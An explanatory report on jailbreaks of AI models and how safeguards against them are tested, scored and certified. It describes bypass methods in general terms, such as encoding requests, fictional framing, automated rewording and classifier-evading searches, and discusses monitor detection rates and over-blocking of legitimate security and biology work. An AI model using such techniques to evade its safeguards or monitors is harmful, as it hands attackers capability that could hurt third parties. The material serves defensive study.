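# Security Testing and Certification of Safeguards in AI Models

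## How bypassing an AI model's safeguards differs from exploiting a software flaw

Large language models are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text. They answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own by operating other programs. Some of these skills can be used to cause harm. A model that finds security holes for a bank's engineers can find the same holes for a thief, and a model that helps a virologist plan an experiment may also help someone who wants to start an outbreak. Companies that offer these models therefore add safeguards, which are technical or access measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. A bypass, which most of the literature calls a jailbreak, is a technique that gets the model to give that help anyway.

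People who test safeguards look for bypasses before hostile users find them, mostly by red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission, as an adversary would. In certification, a body other than the developer formally states that a system or process meets a specified standard. Both practices borrow heavily from computer security, which has decades of experience in finding, scoring and repairing software flaws. How far they can do so is an open question. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI, took it up with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in *From bugs to bypasses*. A bypass resembles a software exploit in that a hostile user makes a product do something its maker meant to prevent. It differs in who gets hurt, what the attacker gains, and how defenders can score or repair the weakness.

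### The layers of safeguards

Developers layer several kinds of safeguard because they expect each to fail sometimes. The innermost is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on examples of declining harmful requests until refusing becomes part of the model's own behaviour. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber bypass tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This layer alone still fails to stop about one in twelve of those requests.

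Classifiers are smaller AI systems that run alongside the model, check the user's requests or the model's replies, and block those they classify as harmful. Other monitors check the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, which may contain signs of misuse that are not apparent from the wording. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 uses both. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* describes a first stage that screens the activations and a classifier that makes the final decision on whatever the first stage flags. The slower check therefore runs on only a small part of the traffic.

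Account monitoring covers more than a single conversation. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that its boundary for cyber requests can vary by user, and applies a stricter boundary, covering a broader range of risky requests, to accounts it assesses as higher risk. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Access limits determine who may use a model. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI reserves a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for approved security users in the Daybreak programme and continues to monitor them.

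Anthropic's June 2026 release shows how much a product's risk depends on these layers. It launched two products on the same day, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reported. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into a competitor's model, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is notified. Mythos 5 answers cybersecurity requests itself. Anthropic also planned a third arrangement for selected biology researchers, which would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

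More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involve no such fallback, and Anthropic says the model performs effectively as well as Mythos 5 in those sessions. So the public product has the hacking skill that Anthropic reserves for vetted partners. Someone who gets past Fable 5's cyber classifiers gains close to the same capability as those partners without being vetted.

### How the software industry handles a flaw

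A software vulnerability is a defect in a product. For example, a program may fail to check the length of an input, which lets an attacker write to memory that should be out of reach. Whoever finds the defect normally reports it privately to the maker. The defect then receives a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which the US non-profit MITRE has run since 1999. The number lets the maker, its customers and security tool developers confirm that they are referring to the same defect in the same versions of the same product.

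Organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw's severity from 0 to 10, to decide what to repair first. The base score combines how hard the flaw is to exploit with how much damage an attacker could do. Difficulty depends on whether the attacker can reach the flaw over a network, needs an account, or must trick a user into clicking something. Damage is judged by the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning whether the attacker can read data, alter it, or stop a system from working. The base score describes the flaw itself, so it stays the same wherever the product runs, although organisations can adjust it for their own circumstances. The maker then writes a patch, a change to the code that removes the defect. Testers can confirm that the old exploit fails against the new version, and honest users seldom notice any difference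 apart from having to update.

### Where a bypass departs from that pattern

A software flaw usually puts the people who own or use the flawed product at risk. When someone bypasses an AI model's safeguards, the developer and its other customers are largely unharmed. The attacker is the user, who gets what they asked for, and the victim is a hospital, a company or a member of the public who may never have used the model.

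Security teams at first had no way to classify harm that begins after a model's response leaves the product. In 2023, Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* extended the company's grading of software flaws to AI products. It added categories for manipulating a model's responses, tampering with its training, and inferring private information from its behaviour. Microsoft rated a manipulated response as more severe if it went directly to other users or fed into decisions about them. If only the attacker saw the response, the case was out of scope as a vulnerability, though Microsoft still asked researchers to report it to the product team as a non-security bug. This was defensible for the products of 2023, because a customer who tricks a chatbot into rudeness harms nobody else. But the rule also excluded the case of a criminal who extracts a working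 attack plan, since only the criminal sees the response, even though the plan can then be used to harm others. The field has since developed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale to measure this kind of harm.

CVSS also misses the harm from bypassing a safeguard. Someone who exploits a software flaw wants data or control of a machine, whereas someone who bypasses a safeguard wants to use the model's skills. The bypass leaks no customer records and takes down no servers, and the developer's systems run as designed. On a strict reading of the scoring rules, a flaw that doesn't affect confidentiality, integrity or availability scores zero, however much damage the model's help later does elsewhere.

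Language models choose their words partly at random, so a harmful request that fails nine times may work on the tenth. Testers therefore report a technique's attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests on which it obtains real help. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, an automated attacker tried to complete short offensive cyber tasks over 400 turns, restarting or rewinding whenever something blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8, SC Media reported. The tasks were mostly simple, so the figures are limited evidence about real attacks.

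Such a rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A technique that works 1% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. The formula is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and account monitoring may block the attacker long before the hundredth. Still, a high refusal rate can be weak protection if nobody watches for repeated failed attempts. Some software exploits are unreliable too, but the underlying defect is either in the code or not, and a patch can remove it.

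A bypass is harder to repair completely than a software flaw because there is no faulty line of code to correct. The developer typically collects examples of the technique and retrains a classifier on them, which shifts the boundary between the requests it allows and those it blocks. In security work, attackers and defenders make very similar requests, so a shift that blocks more attackers also blocks more defenders. The developer may even choose to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through.

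Honest users of Fable 5 have experienced this. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, complained at launch that the model rejected anything tangentially related to cyber, even reading a blog post. Another security researcher, Matt Suiche, found that asking for secure code set off the safeguards. Anthropic later tightened them in response to a bypass. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, objected in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She quoted Anthropic's acknowledgement that the new safeguards "come at the cost of flagging benign requests more often" in routine coding and debugging, which she called the daily work of defence. Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions were affected, but that figure is an average over all users,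 and the share is presumably far higher among security professionals. Retraining does have one advantage over patching, which is that a developer that runs the model on its own servers can apply the repair to every user at once, while software makers wait for customers to install an update.

A CVE number belongs to a particular product or component, but a bypass technique can work on models from different companies, because those models learn in similar ways and can share weaknesses without sharing any code. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried eight published attack methods on Meta's LLaMA 3.1 models and several of them on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two methods that use a second AI model to reword the request drew answers from Claude more than 99% of the time, and they also worked on Meta's models. These methods adapt their wording to each target, so the procedure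 carries over, but an exact prompt might not. However, when an outside partner of Anthropic's tried 30 public techniques on Fable 5, the model complied with none of its single-turn requests for help with planning an attack, developing an exploit or evading defences. A tester who finds a bypass in one company's model therefore has reason to try it on others, but it may not work.

The largest difference concerns severity. CVSS can score a software flaw from the flaw's own properties, but the severity of a bypass depends on what the model can do and what the attacker could already get elsewhere. The difference between these is the capability gain, also called uplift. Anthropic's fallback arrangement reflects this idea. When Opus 4.8 answers a cyber request in place of Fable 5, the user still gets help from a capable model, and the classifier withholds the difference in capability between the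 two models.

Bypassing a model's safeguards may gain an attacker almost nothing if a freely available tool does the same job. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers seen by the NCSC since September were combining widely available hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (unauthorised sellers of access to companies' models). The NCSC said that AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the weaknesses they exploited were not new and the tools the AI agents used provided no new capability. A bypass that unlocked only this level of help in a commercial model would add little to what criminals already have.

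### What can lie behind a safeguard

What the model can do, the other half of the calculation, changed quickly during 2026. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described tests of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network where testers can run attacks without harming anyone. It imitates the network of a fictitious company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no weak route planted by the builders for the model to find.

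GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished; an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, although the institute noted that more time, a larger budget or different prompting might have changed that. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median effort of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour run in the headline was the fastest and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

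This directly affects grading because the same bypass, with the same success rate, would have given an attacker no way through this network in July but a reliable one by November.

Several features of the test limit how far its results apply to real companies. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding, so the runs do not show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access. The range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. However, the models had no internet access, and the institute regards the results as a lower bound on their abilities.

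An earlier assessment, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was more reserved. It concluded that the model could consistently find and exploit high-impact vulnerabilities and pose meaningful risk to real systems, but that it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. A network without a defending team would not test evasion, so the two assessments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. They still have different implications for OpenAI's top risk level, "Critical", which OpenAI defines partly as the ability to devise and carry out a novel end-to-end attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. The AI Security Institute judged that its results supported a Critical rating for both Astra models.

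### Whether a bypass yields the full capability

The Zero Energy runs measured models with their safeguards off. A real attacker has to bypass active safeguards, and many bypasses hide the request in a long fictional scenario or in a code that the model must decipher before it can start the task. If this extra work makes the model perform worse, the attacker gets a less capable model than the one testers measured.

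Nikolić and colleagues named this loss the jailbreak tax. It is hard to measure on harmful requests because judging a weapon design takes an expert, and few outsiders can compare the result with an unrestricted model's. They therefore took harmless questions with known answers, mainly 1,000 biosecurity multiple-choice questions and 1,000 school mathematics problems, and made models treat the topics as forbidden. For Meta's models, they used standing instructions or extra training. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded mathematics problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking, which triggered the model's own refusals. They also reworded problems to mention unicorns and magic potions, to check whether odd wording alone caused errors. Then they applied the attacks and counted correct answers.

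The tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that disappears:

tax = (accuracy without restrictions − accuracy when bypassed) ÷ accuracy without restrictions

The study measured accuracy under a bypass only on the questions the model answered, so refusals did not count as wrong answers. The loss of accuracy varied widely. One of the rewording methods reduced LLaMA 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics by about nine-tenths, and the worst loss in the study was 92%. The largest loss on Claude 3.5 Haiku was 26%. Retraining the model to undo its refusals reduced accuracy by almost nothing, as did filling the prompt with examples of compliance. How often an attack got an answer had no clear relation to how good the answers were. The 405-billion-parameter LLaMA lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones.

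A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a much less reassuring result. The Anthropic team tested 28 bypasses, most of them developed by experienced red-teamers against deployed safeguards, on five Claude models of increasing ability. They also tested one of the models at its highest reasoning setting. The questions came from five biology and science benchmarks and were again harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. For each bypass, the team tried ten ways of phrasing the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

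Averaged over everything, the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. The underlying scores are these, in percent of questions answered correctly:

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, no bypass | Haiku 4.5, mean of 28 bypasses | Opus 4.6 (max. reasoning), no bypass | Opus 4.6 (max. reasoning), mean of 28 bypasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
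| WMDP Bio (hazardous-biology knowledge) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| VCT, text only (virology laboratory problems) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step cloning plans) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

Two-thirds of the stronger model's remaining loss comes from the last row. The average drop on the other four benchmarks is about three percentage points. This is partly because 19 of the 28 bypasses hide the request in some kind of code, which stronger models can decode but weaker ones often cannot.

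The two studies reached different conclusions about whether better models lose less accuracy when their safeguards are bypassed, but Nikolić and colleagues compared three sizes of one model generation, while Zhu and colleagues compared models that differed in generation, training and reasoning effort. Zhu and colleagues also tested only bypasses that can be constructed without a second AI model. This excluded the rewording methods that reduced accuracy most in the earlier study, and including them would probably have made the average loss larger. An attacker can choose the best bypass available, however, and both studies found techniques that barely reduced accuracy. In the later study, this was an automated search that misleads the classifier and leaves the question intact. It got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model,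 and the strongest configuration lost 2% of its accuracy on the harmless benchmarks.

There is little evidence on how bypasses affect a model's performance on long tasks. Zhu and colleagues also tested nine bypasses on a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, which worked as an agent on open-ended biology tasks, with 30 tasks per condition. The bypasses reduced its performance by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% on single questions, and the loss from individual bypasses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%. They call this result preliminary. They had adapted the bypasses by hand, the agent repeatedly dropped the disguise that the bypass required, and a skilled attacker would probably do better. Breaking into a network is also a long task, but nobody has published a comparable measurement for cyberattacks. It is therefore unclear whether a bypassed GPT-6.2 Astra would perform as well as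 the unguarded one did in Zero Energy or much worse.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, should not rely on bypasses making a model less capable. A developer who wants to claim such a loss of capability should measure it for the particular model, bypass and task. The study covers one company's models, and most of its bypasses no longer defeat current classifiers, but the recommendation rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer. For single questions to a leading model, a tester should assume that a good bypass gives an attacker nearly all of the model's capability.

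### Speed bumps and security boundaries

Some security professionals doubt that safeguards should count as security controls. A security boundary is a line that a product's maker promises nobody can cross without permission, such as the one between two customers' accounts, and any crossing is a flaw that the maker must repair. Etay Maor of the network security company Cato Networks told SC Media that the protections on Fable 5 are layered on top of a capability that remains in the model. He called them "speed bumps rather than barricades", meaning that they help slow attackers down but are unlikely to stop those with the time, money and motivation to keep looking for a way past them.

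Moussouris made a sharper argument in June 2026, after a US export-control order had led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 following researchers' report of a bypass. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the requests in the researchers' paper were ordinary defensive ones, like those a programmer makes when repairing faulty code. She argued that removing the capability behind them would make the model worse at repairing code and checking the repairs, and that many other models, including foreign and open-weight ones that anyone can download, would match it within months. If she is right, the safeguard can be bypassed and also hinders defenders, in exchange for protection that will soon end.

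Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal bypass, meaning a single reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. It aims to make the remaining ones take enough time and resources that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Other security measures also rely on delay. Testing laboratories rate burglar-resistant safes by how many minutes they withstand an attack with tools, and websites store passwords in a form that is deliberately slow to guess. Neither measure stops an attacker with unlimited time, but a safe that holds for thirty minutes gives a guard who checks it every twenty a chance to intervene.

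Delaying an attacker helps little unless someone is watching for misuse, so a safeguard's strength depends partly on account monitoring and the 30-day retention of traffic. Delay helps more against a criminal group attacking hundreds of companies, because the group has to keep using its bypass and the developer has many chances to notice. It helps less against someone who needs a single answer about a pathogen, who may need the bypass to work only once.

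The two sides largely agree on when rival models will arrive. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic itself expected other companies to release models of the same class, with fewer protections, within six to twelve months. The NCSC's report that attackers are using cheap open models supports Moussouris on ordinary attacks. It does not settle the question for the skill that the Astra models showed in Zero Energy, which a leading commercial model released in July could not match. Safeguards may delay attackers' access to that skill by some months, and their value depends on how many vulnerabilities defenders fix in that time. Moussouris's complaint about blocked debugging requests therefore matters for security as well as for customers, because a safeguard that slows repairs reduces how much defenders can fix during the delay.

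## Deciding what the safeguards must withstand and what evidence would show it

Safeguards delay attackers but also obstruct honest users, so a developer has to decide how to balance the two before anyone can judge a test result. A 95% refusal rate may be enough for a model that offers little beyond what a search engine does, but far too low for one that can break into a well-defended network. The developer must therefore decide which harms the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, in what form people will get the model, and how much protection is enough.

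### Harms, attackers and forms of release

A threat model describes who might cause which harm, by what route and with what resources. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares developers' wording and shows that their threat models differ even for the same kind of weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a threshold for significant help to people with some technical training who are pursuing known biological or chemical weapons, and Anthropic specifies undergraduate science degrees. Google DeepMind has a single threshold, referring to "low to medium resourced actors" and to additional harm "at severe scale". A trial with science graduates would fit Anthropic's wording but would not show what a medium-resourced group could do.

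The attacker's time, money and accounts also need numbers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) defines a novice attacker as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts a project as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Accounts matter because an attacker with only one loses access when the developer bans it, while an attacker who can buy verified identities can start again the next day.

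Evidence that a safeguard stops novices does little to show that it would stop better-equipped attackers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state laboratory has trained staff and can work for years, so a bypass that takes a novice two months might require relatively little effort from it.

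How a model is released determines which safeguards the developer can use. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share a model but need separate requirements because Anthropic vets only the users of Mythos 5. A version that customers can retrain, or that runs on a partner's cloud service, may lack some of the monitoring on the developer's own site. If people can download the model, most of the safeguards outside the model itself no longer apply.

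How much protection is enough depends on the severity of the harm and the capability gain, and no single test measures both. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, convenes a working group on this problem with Concordia AI (NTI, 2026). The group distinguishes evaluations of the underlying model, a configured product, a set of safeguards, and how access to AI changes what people can do, and notes that none of them directly measures biological risk. A plan should therefore specify which claim each test will support.

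### Five principles for evaluating safeguards

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* set out five steps for making and recording these decisions. The developer first states its requirements. If a usage policy forbids users to carry out cyberattacks with the model, for example, the Institute recommends requiring the safeguards to prevent users from being able to do so. The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and state its assumptions, such as that a banned user cannot easily open another account.

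The next step is a safeguards plan, which lists the measures the developer intends to use. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, stop someone who already has access from getting harmful help. Access safeguards keep attackers out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other measures effective over time. The plan does not cover protection against theft of the model. The developer may withhold commercially sensitive details from some readers.

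In the third step, the developer documents evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This evidence can include red-teaming of the whole system or single components, tests on existing sets of harmful requests, and automated attacks by other AI systems. The Institute wants third parties to gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.

The developer then writes a plan for regular reassessment, because new bypasses appear after release and the safeguards change. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tracks how models respond to biology requests, found in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that scores shifted from one day to the next, and takes this as evidence that developers modify their safeguards over time. A test report can therefore be out of date within days.

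Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are enough, and writes a justification of why the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to meet them. The Institute encourages developers to ask relevant outsiders to critique this justification and to publish it, with redactions if necessary.

These five steps cover what a developer should write down but not how strong the safeguards must be, so a developer can complete them all while setting itself an easy requirement. The AI Security Institute discussed this gap in a later post, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which covers what to measure and what threshold to set for a given level of risk.

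### Why "no bypass is possible" is not a usable requirement

The simplest threshold would be zero successful attacks, and the White House made a demand of this kind over Fable 5 in June 2026. No test can show that a product meets this threshold, because there are far too many possible prompts to try them all, and the next attack could work even after ten thousand have failed.

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the stronger claim that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. The proof uses Gregory Chaitin's later form of the theorem, which concerns the length of the shortest program that can print a given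 text.

A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. For any *n*, only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each prints at most one prompt, so infinitely many forbidden prompts have no program that short. Suppose a checker could prove this about one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches all prompts and proofs until the checker confirms a case, and prints that prompt. The program's length is fixed except for the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. For large *n*, the program is therefore much shorter than *n*, yet it prints a prompt that no program so short can print. This is a contradiction, so for large *n* the checker can never prove the statement about any forbidden prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

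Vassilev's proof does not quite support the conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The checker fails to prove a fact about how compressible a prompt is, but the paper does not show that it would therefore fail to recognise the prompt as harmful. A filter also does not need to prove that a prompt is harmful before blocking it. It can block everything it cannot confirm to be safe, and a filter that blocks every prompt lets no attack through. Such a filter would be useless, so the practical problem is to stop attackers while still serving honest users, and the theorem does not account for honest users.

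Real models also accept prompts of limited length, so a complete list of forbidden prompts exists in principle. Vassilev extends the theorem to this case, but he also names a more convincing obstacle, that there are not enough resources on Earth to test every prompt within the limit. He adds that a question about how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief, and the wording alone may not show which.

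The proof doesn't show how to find a bypass, how long the search would take, or how useful the resulting answer would be. Defenders can still influence the search time and the answer's usefulness. In NIST's account of the work, Vassilev recommends constant red-teaming, continuous updates, and preparations to limit damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have.

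A requirement stated in effort or money can be tested. For example, the developer might require that skilled testers with ordinary accounts need more than a certain number of hours to find a universal bypass. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives such figures from a public challenge on an earlier set of classifiers. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, four got past them on all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. In its later bounty programme, Anthropic paid up to $26,000 for a universal bypass, or at most $520 an hour for 50 hours' work.

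The cost of breaking a safeguard measures only what the first person to find a technique must spend. Once someone publishes the technique, other attackers can use it at almost no cost, so a requirement also needs to limit how long a published bypass can keep working.

### A written boundary: Fable 5's four categories

Someone has to define what help is forbidden before testers can measure the effort needed to obtain it. After Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

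| Category | Examples | Intended response of the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing malware, evading security tools | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, moving through a network after a break-in, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
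| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; most blocks are errors |

Anthropic prohibits actions that help attackers far more than defenders, or that could do very great harm. It blocks even those that defenders regularly use, such as techniques for evading security tools. High-risk dual-use requests are part of a security professional's ordinary work. They differ from an attacker's requests in who is asking and with whose permission, which a classifier that reads only the conversation often cannot establish. A better classifier therefore solves only part of the problem, and vetting users has to solve the rest.

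Whether the safeguards should block a request to find vulnerabilities depends on what other models can do. Anthropic wants to block the request if only Fable 5 can find that kind of flaw, but considers it better to let defenders use Fable 5 to find and fix flaws that many widely available models can find. To know whether a result breaches the requirement, a tester must therefore run the same task on other models, and the answer may change when a competitor releases a new one. The list also names things that these classifiers are not meant to stop, including scams that involve no malware and attempts to make the model reveal its standing instructions, so a researcher who achieves one of these has not broken the cyber safeguards.

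Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it made the safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch, partly to limit the harm from bypasses. Someone who tricks the classifier slightly may get only help that was blocked out of caution, such as finding a simple flaw. A narrow bypass that goes further unlocks one harmful behaviour, which is still less serious than a universal bypass.

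This makes it easier to tell whether a bypass has defeated the classifier's setting or the safeguard's purpose. It also gives the developer a defence, since almost any embarrassing result can be described afterwards as a margin case. Publishing a list in advance limits the use of that defence, but Anthropic published this one only after the dispute over the June bypass.

A safety margin also blocks requests from honest users. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because, it said, the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it, which reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Ordinary questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework benefited most. Requests about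 virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The cyber safeguards followed a similar course. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, reports that Anthropic estimated programmers using Fable 5.1, released in September, would see about 60% fewer interventions per session than with the previous safeguards. Anthropic still kept a wide margin, citing the new model's greater cyber capabilities, and said Fable 5.1's classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

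Blocking fewer requests is an improvement only if the safeguard still blocks harmful ones. Anthropic quantified the improvement for biology users, but said of harmful and dual-use content only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on it. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) calls refusal rate too coarse a measure for this reason, and argues that an evaluation must cover both the useful performance a safeguard preserves and the legitimate access it restricts. A requirement should therefore set one limit on the harmful help a safeguard lets through and another on the legitimate requests it blocks.

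### From hours of attack to a threshold for action

A safety case connects such measurements to a decision about release. The term comes from industries with serious physical hazards, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". The simplest case for an AI model is that it lacks the ability to cause the harm. Once a model has that ability, the developer must base the case on its safeguards.

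Clymer and colleagues, who include staff of the AI Security Institute, worked through such an argument for an imaginary developer that wants to show its assistant, with safeguards, adds less than a stated amount of expected harm each year. The safeguards include refusal training, identity checks, classifiers on requests and replies, account bans, a bounty for reporting bypasses, and retraining every 24 hours on newly found bypasses.

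Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps to causing the harm. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, in any order and with any wording. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Each red-teamer's results form a curve relating hours spent evading the safeguards to requests answered.

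The developer measures account bans separately. During the main test, it tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, lets them continue, and adds time to their score. A different team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that testers cannot use.

The testers must be at least as capable as the attackers they stand in for. Clymer and colleagues give them a cash budget and access to the internet, other AI models and techniques sold on black markets. They also pay bonuses for success and exclude the developer's shareholders, who may prefer to see the model released.

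A model of capability gain then converts the curves into risk. For any version of the assistant, the expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* the average damage from a successful one, *p(t)* the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time *t* on it, and *f(t)* the distribution of how long attackers persist. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded one. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

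In the formula, safeguards lengthen the time an attacker needs. An attacker who needs *r* useful requests and sends *Q* a day takes *r/Q* days with an unguarded model and *r/Q + E(r)* days with safeguards, where *E(r)* is the evasion time the red team measured. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 answers give an attacker a one-in-ten chance of success. At two a day, that takes 20 days without safeguards. If evasion adds 60 days, the attacker reaches the same chance on day 80. The safeguards reduce risk to the extent that attackers give up between day 20 and day 80.

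The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below its threshold, and keeps testing afterwards. If the estimate approaches the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal bypass. With their example values, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still had to carry out long projects. They chose the one-month limit arbitrarily, and a month would be much too long for a harm that takes a few days. They leave open how to handle harms of that kind and harms that need only a few answers.

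They also call the calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false, although a developer can compensate by choosing conservative values. For example, the model assumes that attackers consider only the time an attack takes, and not money or the fear of arrest. It also assumes that attempts are independent and that their number is fixed. Several claims are supported only by expert judgement, including the claims that the test requests are representative and that the values are conservative. The structure is still useful because a critic can see which judgement the conclusion depends on and dispute it.

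### Which numbers matter most

A much simpler calculation, with invented figures, shows how sensitive such estimates are to their inputs. Suppose 1,000 people a year want to misuse a model, 2% of them persist long enough to find a bypass, and monitoring stops 90% of those. Then 20 people a year find a bypass and 2 of them get through. Without monitoring, all 20 would get through. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

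| Would-be attackers a year | Share who find a bypass | Share of those whom monitoring stops | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 90% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 80% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 95% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 90% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 90% | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 90% | 20 |

Monitoring affects the outcome most in this example. A drop in its detection rate from 90% to 80% doubles the number of attackers who get through, because the share it misses rises from 10% to 20%. The detection rate is also hard to measure, since a developer can count the attackers that monitoring catches but not those it misses. Planted tests by red-teamers give some indication of the rate, provided that the red-teamers behave like real attackers.

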